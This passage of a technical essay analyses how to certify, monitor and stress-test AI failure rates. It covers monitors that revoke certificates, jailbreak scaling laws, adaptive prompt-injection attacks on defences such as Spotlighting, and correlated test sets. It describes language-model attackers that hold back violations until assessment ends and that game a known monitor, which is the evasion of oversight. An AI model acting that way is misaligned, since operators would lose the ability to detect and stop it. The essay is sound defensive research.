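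All 48 assessments ended in a certificate. The attacked continuations had 96 violations in 192 tasks. The unattacked continuations had none in 191 tasks, and one more task was unfinished. Counting the unfinished task as a violation, the attacker caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29. An earlier trial had put v at 50%, for which the formula predicts 2 extra violations per four tasks.

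Hiding the moment of certification would help only partly. Attackers with unreliable evidence about whether the assessment had ended caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 for attackers with no such evidence and about 4 expected for attackers with full information. The difference between 2.07 and 1.41 is uncertain, because it shrinks to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero, if every missing outcome counts against it.

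Singh has not released the code or the records of individual trials, so other researchers can check the proofs but not the experiments.

### A monitor that can revoke the certificate

If the damage comes from ending inspection, the obvious remedy is to continue it and allow the operator to revoke the certificate. The same kind of score works in reverse, with a high score now counting as evidence that the system fails too often. Let K be the number of failures in the first t trials after release. For a suspected failure rate r above p₀, the score is

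L(r) = (r/p₀)^K × ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K).

An operator who picks a single value of r can miss failure rates above p₀. With p₀ = 22.5% and r = 88%, the score tends to fall whenever the actual failure rate is below 57.8%, so an attacker who makes half of all trials fail has a fair chance of never causing an alarm.

Singh's mixture monitor closes this gap by averaging the scores for H rates, evenly spaced between p₀ and 1, where H is the planned number of trials. When the average M reaches 1/α, the operator revokes the certificate and stops the system permanently. If nobody attacks and the failure probability never exceeds p₀, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period to α.

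The monitor also limits what any attacker can do, even one who knows the rule and sees the current score. As long as there is no alarm, M is below 1/α. Since M is the average of H positive scores, each of them must be below H/α, including the one for the rate closest to the observed failure rate K/t. But that score is at least roughly

exp(2t × (K/t − p₀)²),

so it would exceed H/α if K/t were far above p₀. Working this out for at least eight planned trials gives

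K − p₀t ≤ √(½H × (ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

The left side is the number of failures beyond what the reference rate allows. On the right, ε makes up for the gaps between the H rates, and the final 1 covers the failure that sets off the alarm.

For 100 trials, a reference rate of 22.5% and α = 5%, the bound is about 21.6 excess failures. The reference rate already allows 22.5 failures, so the total is about 44. Singh calculates that the best attacker with v = 88% would on average get 13.7 excess failures past the mixture monitor and 35.2 past a monitor for the single rate of 88%. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so over 10,000 trials it is about 257 excess failures, or 2.6% of trials.

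Excess failures here are those above the reference rate. If the system's true failure rate without an attack is 10% and the reference rate is 22.5%, an attacker can cause another 12.5 failures per 100 trials without any of them counting as excess.

The formula is of little use for rare failures, because ε becomes large. With p₀ = 0.1%, 10,000 demands and α = 5%, it allows 1,145 excess failures. But calculating M directly for these values shows that the alarm always comes by the 27th failure, whatever the attacker does. Without monitoring, the waiting attacker in the earlier example caused about 4,850 failures.

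### The monitor against a live attacker

Singh also ran the monitors during banking tasks, with a reference rate and a false-alarm limit of 5% each. The attacker was a language model that knew the monitor's rule and its current score. Each of the 48 runs had 24 assigned tasks:

| | Violations per run | Runs stopped | Tasks carried out per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, no monitor | 12.00 | 0 of 48 | 24.00 |
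| Attacker, monitor for a single rate of 50% | 4.71 | 38 of 48 | 16.69 |
| Attacker, mixture monitor | 3.81 | 45 of 48 | 12.21 |
| No attacker, both monitors | 0 | 0 of 48 | 24.00 |

Much of the improvement comes from stopping runs early. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. By that calculation, shorter runs account for about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided, and the attacker holding back more accounts for the other 2.3. Stopping early also left users without about half of the tasks they had asked for.

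An attacker using the best strategy against the mixture monitor would have caused more violations, an average of 5.62 per run by Singh's calculation. Monitoring also achieves little in short deployments, because evidence takes time to build up. In Singh's test on recorded runs of four tasks, the mixture monitor reduced violations only from 2.00 to 1.56 per run.

### Trusted records and harms that can wait

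As Singh notes, the EU's AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, call for monitoring after release. How much protection monitoring gives depends on how reliably and quickly someone records failures.

The bound is based on recorded failures, so it doesn't cover those that nobody notices. For a chatbot, people or another model must judge the replies and record the failures. The conversation monitor that Pratap and colleagues audited missed most jailbreaks. An attacker who can alter the records can avoid setting off any alarm.

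The operator may also lack the resources to check every reply. Suppose the operator of the system with 10,000 demands can review only 100 of them, chosen at random, and runs the monitor on those. The monitor raises the alarm by the third failure that reviewers see. Reviewers see only one failure in 100 on average, so about 300 failures will have happened, on average, by the time they see the third.

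Some outcomes become known only long after the event. If reviewers need a week to confirm each failure, an attacker has an extra week to attack the system after the failure that should have stopped it. For automated risk decisions with such delays, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes monitoring proxy signals until the outcomes are known. It also points out that harmless changes in the data shouldn't trigger costly interventions.

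An alarm can't undo a harm that has already happened. If a single detailed answer about a weapon is enough to cause a disaster, stopping at even the first failure is too late, let alone the 27th. Singh concludes that monitoring can't replace a reliable control on the action itself when the harm is irreversible.

For some physical systems, operators can look for earlier warning signs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies a similar score to barrier certificates, which are mathematical functions intended to show that a controller keeps a machine out of dangerous states. The monitor checks whether the machine's behaviour still meets the condition the safety argument depends on. If it doesn't, the monitor can trigger a prepared response, in principle before the machine reaches a dangerous state.

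Revocation also gives attackers a new target. The limit on false alarms applies only when nobody is attacking. Someone who wants to shut down a competitor's service could cause 27 failures on purpose, and the monitor would, as designed, revoke the service's certificate.

### Repairs and repeated tests

After an alarm, the operator usually wants to repair the system and bring it back, which requires a new certificate.

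Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, warn that a patch may look successful because it blocks the exact prompts developers use to evaluate it, yet still fail on close variants or make the model refuse harmless prompts with similar wording. They screened 15,314 English prompts on eight open models and selected 400 clear failures as targets for repair. For each one, their benchmark generates harmful variants with the same intent, which a good patch should block, and harmless prompts with the same structure or key terms, which it should let through.

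Repeating the original test can't detect a patch that is too narrow. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of prompts, and a test of 2,995 prompts turns up 15 failures. The developer trains the model to refuse those 15 prompts and reruns the test. The model now has no failures, so the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate, but it still fails on about 0.5% of new prompts.

The developer has become adaptive like an attacker, perhaps without intending to cheat. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) warns that even an independent test set loses its value through such adaptation, and that the rate of false approvals can rise drastically.

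Using fresh prompts for every test solves the problem but requires many prompts. To certify ten successive versions at a failure rate of 0.1%, with at most a 5% chance of any false certificate, each version must answer 5,296 fresh prompts without a failure, for a total of 52,960 prompts.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, a method for using one holdout set (data that developers reserve for testing) many times. Thresholdout limits how much the developer can learn from each test.

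The developer can study one set of examples freely, but only a program can access the holdout set. When the developer submits a model, the program compares the model's average results on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point plus random noise, the program returns the average on the open set, which the developer could already calculate. If they differ by more, the model has probably overfitted, meaning that it fits the open examples better than new ones. The program then returns the holdout average with random noise added, and it stops answering questions after doing this a fixed number of times.

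The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing individual records. Replacing one holdout example barely changes the probabilities of the program's answers, so the developer can't learn enough about particular examples to fit a model to them. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted models grows more slowly than the square of that size.

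In one test of Thresholdout, an analyst had to predict random labels, so no method could be right more than 50% of the time. She had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 meaningless variables, and she combined the 500 variables that seemed most useful on both sets. The result appeared more than 63% accurate on the ordinary holdout set. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%.

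Thresholdout is poorly suited to certifying rare failures because it keeps its answers within a fixed margin of the true value. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.2% requires a margin of at most 0.1 percentage points. At that margin, with the constants in the theorem, answering ten questions at 95% confidence with a budget of one would require about ten billion holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those constants for direct use, and their experiment used settings lower than the proof requires.

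A certificate needs only a pass or a fail, and another method in the same paper, SparseValidate, returns just a yes or no. Its proof works by counting. The first version that a developer submits can't depend on the holdout set. The second can depend on it only through the first answer, so there are two possible second versions, then four possible third versions, and so on. For ten versions that makes

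1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023

possible systems. If the chance that any one bad system passes is at most 0.05/1,023, the chance of even one false certificate is at most 5%. For a failure rate of 0.1%, this takes 9,922 prompts without a failure, and the same prompts can serve for all ten versions. That is less than a fifth of the 52,960 fresh prompts.

This works only if the developer never sees the prompts or learns which of them caused a failure. The developer needs a separate set of open prompts to find out what to repair. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* controls the errors over a similar tree of possible versions. Its method saves further data by having the developer describe a hypothetical series of updates in advance, because similar versions tend to get similar results.

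Repeated approvals can also let a system get worse in small steps. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, and finds in simulations that it is frequent under simple approval policies. If each version may be 0.05 percentage points worse than the one before, twenty approvals can add one percentage point to the failure rate. Testing every version against the same limit avoids this.

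Even a perfectly secret holdout set goes out of date, because attackers are likely to change their methods once a patch blocks the old ones.

Monitoring copes better with frequent updates. Its limit on false alarms requires only that the next trial's failure probability stays at or below p₀ when nobody attacks, and its limit on excess failures holds for any sequence of outcomes. Neither requires the system to stay the same, so a developer can install routine patches without resetting the score. A new count starts only when the operator relaunches the system after an alarm. In the example with 10,000 demands, each relaunch lets an attacker cause up to 27 more failures, so monthly relaunches could allow 324 in a year.

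## How much faster repeated and adaptive attempts find failures

Much of the disagreement about certified rates depends on how many fewer attempts an attacker needs to find a failure than a tester who draws inputs at random. Researchers have rarely measured this directly. If attackers are ten times as fast, a developer can allow for this by certifying a failure rate ten times lower than the one required. If they are a million times as fast, no affordable test leaves enough margin, and the case for proofs, effort measurements or monitoring is stronger.

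### Trying again without learning anything

The simplest attacker draws k independent inputs from the test distribution and learns nothing from the replies. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 0.1%, ten attempts give a 1% chance of at least one success, 100 give 9.5%, and 1,000 give 63%. The first success takes 1,000 attempts on average.

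The same formula gives the figure of 2,995 clean trials for a 0.1% claim, so an attacker who makes that many attempts on a system that fails at exactly 0.1% has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The certificate therefore guarantees very little against someone who can make as many attempts as the tester, even if that person has no skill. To keep this attacker's chance of success below 5%, the failure rate has to be below about 0.0017%, and certifying that takes roughly 175,000 clean trials.

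### Weak inputs

An average failure rate of 0.1% can hide large differences between inputs. Suppose that 1% of inputs fail 10% of the time and the rest never fail. The average is still 0.1%, and a test that runs each input once can't distinguish this system from one that fails on every input with probability 0.1%. For an attacker, the difference is large:

| Attempts | A fresh random input each time | One random input, repeated | A weak input, repeated |
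|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | More than 99.9% |

If someone keeps repeating one randomly chosen input, there is a 99% chance that it never fails. Someone who already has a weak input needs only ten attempts on average to find a failure, compared with 1,000 using fresh random inputs.

Finding a weak input is harder. If the attacker learns only that an attempt failed, the chance that this input is weak drops from 1% to 0.9%, so trying a new input is always better than retrying the same one. The first success then takes 1,000 attempts on average, and the attacker can't lower that average by using the record of failed attempts.

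To do better, the attacker needs more information. Suppose the system refuses weak inputs differently from other inputs, perhaps by hesitating or answering part of the request. An attacker who recognises the difference needs an average of 100 fresh inputs to find a weak one and about nine more attempts to cause a failure. The total is 109 attempts, about a ninth of 1,000. If weak inputs also resemble one another, the attacker can try inputs closer to them and may need even fewer attempts.

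Real systems do have weak inputs. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, resampled prompts that had already got a harmful answer and found that they worked again about 20% of the time. The corresponding figure in the example above is 10%. (A weak input is worth even more if its finder passes it on to other people.)

### Why success follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues studied an attack in which a program randomly changes the text of a harmful request, such as its capitalization, and sends new versions until it gets a harmful answer or reaches its limit. The attack involves no learning. The researchers applied it to 159 requests from HarmBench and checked by hand every answer that their automatic grader flagged.

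On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.6% of the requests succeeded when each was sent once, unaltered. With 100 altered versions of each request, the attack success rate (the share of requests that succeeded at least once) was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. Altering the requests raised the rate more than repetition alone did. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate was 24% with 500 altered versions of each request, about 3.5 times the rate with 500 repetitions of the original wording. On GPT-4o, the rate with altered versions was 22 times the rate with repetitions.

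Writing ASR for the attack success rate and N for the number of attempts, Hughes and colleagues found that for most models

−ln(ASR) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law. When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side is roughly the share of requests that still fail. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts nearly halves −ln(ASR). Power laws fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

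Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that the power law is puzzling. If a request succeeds with probability 1% per attempt, the chance that every attempt has failed is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. This decline is exponential, which is much faster than a power law. Individual requests did decline this way when they checked, and only the average over requests declined slowly.

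The explanation is that requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has four equally large groups of requests, with success rates per attempt of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. These are the shares that succeed at least once:

| Attempts per request | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | 0.01% group | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 19% |
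| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 91% |

Each group goes from mostly failing to almost always succeeding within about two rows. But the groups make this change one after another, so the average rises by about 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase in attempts through the middle of the table.

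With many levels of difficulty instead of four, the same reasoning gives a power law. Let θ be a request's success rate per attempt. After k attempts, the requests that still fail are mostly those with θ below about 1/k. If the share of requests with θ below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, then the share that still fails after k attempts is roughly proportional to k^(−b). In the simplest case, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average failure probability is

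∫ (1 − θ)^k dθ = 1/(k + 1),

which is a power law with b = 1 for large k. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law in attempts requires this pattern near zero, under mild conditions, and that the pattern always produces one.

Their account also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception. The success rate against it rose faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the budget, leaving no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

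A power law in attempts is therefore not evidence that an attacker is learning, because blind repetition on requests of unequal difficulty can produce one by itself. The power law also describes only the average across requests, so a developer worried about a particular request needs to know that request's own θ.

### What the 2026 papers dispute

If the law is stable, a laboratory can test with a small number of attempts and calculate what a larger number would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method for this. (They are a different group from the creators of PROSAC.) They assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its shape near zero depends mainly on α, so the share of requests that still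 fail falls as N^(−α). Given the success rate after n attempts, the prediction for a larger number N is

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted rate is 84% for 1,000 attempts. With α at 0.2 it would be 75%, so the forecast depends on a good estimate of α, which comes from how often each request succeeded in the small test. In their experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts from a test with 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

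Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the 15th. Comparing them on single attempts would have misidentified the more dangerous attack. They warn that the fitted parameters may change with a different set of requests. A certified rate is similarly limited to its test distribution.

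Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can make the failures run out exponentially. They studied repeated sampling after adding a prompt that another attack, such as GCG, had already optimised. Their formula for the share that still fails after k attempts is, for large k,

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The constant μ is zero if some requests are almost perfectly safe, which makes the formula an ordinary power law. It is positive if every request has some minimum chance of success per attempt. If that minimum is 1%, fewer than one request in 20,000 will withstand 1,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, whereas a stronger GPT model followed the power law under attack.

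Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law with a fixed exponent and the final exponential phase. In experiments on small open-weight models, the exponent was about 0.1 after two attempts and above 2 after several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely hard requests, which makes the exponent rise slowly with the number of attempts.

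To compare the methods, Biroli fitted them to at most 100 altered versions of each request and predicted the share that would still fail after up to 10,000. The new model was wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on average. The Beta model was wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one version of Qwen2.5 and almost 2 on another, though on the smaller version the two models were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Feng and colleagues reported results for 1,000 attempts, and much of the disagreement is therefore about numbers of attempts beyond the range where the Beta model has done well.

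Biroli attributes the exponential finish to the limited size of benchmarks. The same thing happens in the four-group example, where only the hardest group is left after 10,000 attempts and almost nothing is left after 100,000, because the benchmark contains no harder requests. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential finish came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. But Biroli's experiments used random alterations, not the optimised prompts that Halder and colleagues added, so the subset analysis doesn't rule out that an optimised prompt really gives every request a minimum chance of success.

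Extrapolating from a small test with a fixed power law predicts too few successes at large budgets if the exponent rises or the decline becomes exponential. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were also consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. A developer should therefore treat such a forecast as an estimate that may well be too low, not as an upper limit.

### Forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000

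These curves all describe repeated attempts at the same requests. A developer may also want to know how likely the worst of many different queries is to cause a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a test in which no query has produced a failure. For each query d, they estimate f(d), the probability that the system fails when it receives d. A query that got a harmless reply may have a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in a billion. That difference is useful evidence, which a simple count of failures leaves out.

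They convert each f(d) into a score,

s(d) = −ln(−ln f(d)),

which rises as f(d) rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above s should fall in a straight line as s increases. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to scores too rare to have appeared.

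If the line holds, −ln f for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a failure probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln f has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. The forecast failure probability is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A developer who saw only harmless replies to 1,000 queries could therefore expect a deployment with 100,000 queries to include one that fails about once in 60 uses.

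To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that the tested model would reply with a particular harmful sentence, which takes far less computation than generating thousands of replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

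Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Forecasts improved with larger tests. Only 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest ones. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku generated complete replies and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would have a failure probability above 50%.

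The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt to the replies they get. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt, and leave the effect of the resulting shift in queries to later work. A developer can therefore use their forecasts to extrapolate to many more draws from the tested distribution, but not to predict the success of an attacker who searches for queries that the distribution would almost never produce.

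Jones and colleagues compared two ways a red-teamer could spend a fixed budget, on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Their forecasts were right about which model was the better source of attacks in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the source that was more often better. Where the true difference was more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one of their examples, ten times as many queries from the cheap model beat the expensive model's better ones, so a more skilled source of attacks doesn't necessarily find the worst failure first.

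### What counts as a success

Any comparison of these curves depends on the judge that decides which replies are harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the simplest criterion, which counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. When a language model also judged how specific and convincing each reply was, the success rate fell to 2.7% and the attack dropped from first to last among the eight. Many of the replies had only translated the request back into English.

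Changing the number of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. Against one model, an attack that rewrites the request led one based on fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both to five replies per request, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole change.

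In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to Llama 2 100 times in its original wording. In the main benchmark, a single plain request had never succeeded against this model by either criterion. After 100 repetitions, the success rate was 100% by the refusal-phrase criterion and 50% by the stricter judge. Some replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

Repeated attempts magnify judging errors. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but a judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. After 100 attempts per request, the reported attack success rate will be 63%. The distortion is greatest for the hardest requests, because their true success rates may be lower than the judge's error rate. False alarms would also give every request a minimum measured success rate, and in Halder and colleagues' formula a minimum of this kind makes the curve turn exponential.

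In Biroli's results, one automated judge flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. In a blind check, human readers found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. Biroli's extrapolations remained accurate with either judge, but the success rates differed between judges.

Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this by checking flagged answers by hand. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating exactly what counts as success, checking the judge's accuracy, giving competing attacks equal numbers of replies, and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts.

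### When attackers adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that use information from earlier replies, unlike random alterations and repeated sampling. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, attacking each with methods adapted to it. The originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero, but the adapted attacks raised them above 90% for most of the defences.

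In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the system's responses and uses the most promising inputs to propose new ones. In the search-based version, one language model writes the inputs and another rates the responses from 1 to 10. The researchers explain that recording only success or failure would make the process little more than a random search. This agrees with the example of weak inputs, in which an attacker gains an advantage in reaching the first success only by learning from failed attempts.

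The most quoted results concern the defences Spotlighting, which marks the text a model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's instructions after any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that AgentDojo's static attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

The size of the jump depends on the underlying model, as these results for the search-based attack show. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist prompt injections:

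| Defence | Model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| None | MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Spotlighting | MetaSecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | 37 |
| PIGuard (a detector) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
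| PIGuard (a detector) | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 |

The 1% for Spotlighting was measured on MetaSecAlign. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack already succeeded in 28% of cases, so the increase was much smaller, and with GPT-5 Mini, more than half of the searches failed. The medians leave out searches that had found nothing after 800 queries, so they understate how hard the stronger combinations were to break. Even so, PIGuard more than tripled the median for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A defence that most attackers eventually beat can still require more attempts, which matters if security is measured by attacker effort.

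Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers may not be comparable across defences, because they mostly used each defence's original evaluation and benchmark, and attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to succeed. They also deliberately gave the attacker generous resources, because they were testing whether a defence could withstand a strong attack, not how much work the attack would take.

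The jump from 1% to 99% doesn't show how much adaptation speeds up an attack, because the static attack uses one fixed template, while the search can send up to 800 queries. If the template had a 1% chance of success in every scenario and attempts were independent, repeating it 800 times would succeed in 99.97% of scenarios without any adaptation, with a median of 69 attempts. But the published rates are also compatible with the template always working in one of Nasr and colleagues' 80 scenarios and never working in the other 79. In that case, 800 repetitions would still succeed in only about 1% of scenarios, and nearly all of the increase would be due to better inputs.

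One of their results does isolate a single advantage, the attacker's knowledge of the defence. The defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a different task to check whether untrusted text is causing the model's actions. The search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence they could compare the participants with the automated search. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who attempted all 29 managed 75%, and the other two who did so managed less than the search. The collective figure benefits from the large number of people who tried each case, whereas the search ran only once. (Counting queries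 also ignores the hours that people spent thinking about each one.)

The competition also shows how much the definition of success matters. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, at one of its two reasoning settings, only 0.9% of submissions succeeded, but by the collective measure that challenge counts as a complete success for the attackers.

These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates don't describe models released in 2026. The bug bounties that Cunningham and colleagues reported are more recent, but their rates are averages over many people's queries, so they don't show how one attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt.

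### An experiment with matched budgets

The closest comparison between blind and adaptive attempts involves Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to interrupt its own harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues randomly altered HarmBench requests and succeeded on 52% of them after 10,000 attempts each. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model against the defence and reached 100% on HarmBench. This suggests that adaptive attempts find failures that blind ones reach very slowly, if at all. But the two groups used different judges and budgets, and training the attacker took many additional queries.

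A proper measurement would use one system, one set of harmful goals and one judge whose error rate the researchers had measured. It would compare at least three kinds of attempts at each goal:

- fresh prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution
- repeated attempts with one prompt, with and without random alterations
- an adaptive search that sees every reply

Each attack would get the same number of queries, including any used for training or practice. The researchers would run each attack several times, because Nasr and colleagues found that the results of their search varied a lot between runs. They would then plot the share of goals achieved after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries. The total would include goals that no attack achieved.

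The shapes of the curves would matter as much as their heights. If the adaptive search always achieves with 20 queries what random prompts achieve with 1,000, the speed-up is 50, and a developer who wants the equivalent of a 0.1% failure rate against this attacker could try to certify 0.002% for random prompts. That would take about 150,000 trials without a failure, which is a lot but possible. But if random prompts level off at half of the goals while the adaptive search reaches nearly all of them, no single factor connects the two curves, and certifying a lower rate can't make up for the difference.

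For very safe systems, it might take hundreds of thousands of random queries to produce any failures. Jones and colleagues' forecasts could replace some of those queries, since they assume that users don't adapt, which is true of random prompts. The forecasts can't replace queries in the same way for the adaptive curve. That curve also applies only to existing search methods, so developers would have to measure it again whenever somebody found a better one.

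## How shared prompts and other correlated inputs change the evidence and the harm

An attacker may need hundreds of queries to find a prompt that works, but anyone else can then copy it. As copies spread, many demands succeed or fail together. Test prompts can also be correlated when testers write many versions of a few ideas.

Correlated test prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, so the usual formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is too low. In use, correlation alone doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes them cluster. People who share prompts also pick the ones that cause failures, which raises the expected number.

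### What a correlated test is worth

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 3,000 prompts, with 30 variants of each of 100 templates, finds no failures and claims an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. The strength of its evidence depends on how strongly the variants of a template are correlated.

Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so that each outcome has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between two variants of the same template, and suppose that different templates are independent. The variance of the number of failures among the m variants of one template is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

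mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the variants were independent, the variance would be only mσ². Survey statisticians call the extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would estimate the failure rate equally well.

With 30 variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 3,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 194 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3/194, or about 1.5%, which is 15 times what the company claimed. Writing more variants would hardly help, because with 100 templates the effective sample size cannot exceed 100/0.5 = 200. Spreading the same 3,000 prompts over 200 templates would raise the effective sample size to 375.

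Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is only a rough method, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. This model gives each template its own failure rate from a Beta distribution and treats the variants as independent once that rate is fixed. For a clean test of 100 templates with 30 variants each, the two methods give these 95% upper bounds:

| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | Bound from the rule of three | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
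|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.04 | 1,389 | 0.22% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.39% | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 0.74 | 134 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The two bounds differ because they make different assumptions about how failures are spread over the templates. Suppose a few templates are weak, with half of their variants failing, and the others never fail. The correlation is then about 0.5. A weak template almost always produces a failure within 30 variants, so a test that includes one is almost never clean. A clean test of 100 templates therefore limits the share of weak ones to about 3%, and the failure rate to about 1.5%. No other mix of templates with the same average failure rate and correlation is more likely to pass. The Beta distribution also includes many slightly weak templates, which give the test more chances to find a failure. If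 nobody knows how the failures are spread, 1.5% is the safer figure.

### Measured correlations

A clean test can't reveal its own ρ, because outcomes that never vary provide nothing to correlate. The usual correction in language-model evaluation has the same problem. Miller proposed it in 2024 for questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates it. With s for the score on a question, s̄ for the average score and SE₀ for the ordinary standard error, the clustered standard error is

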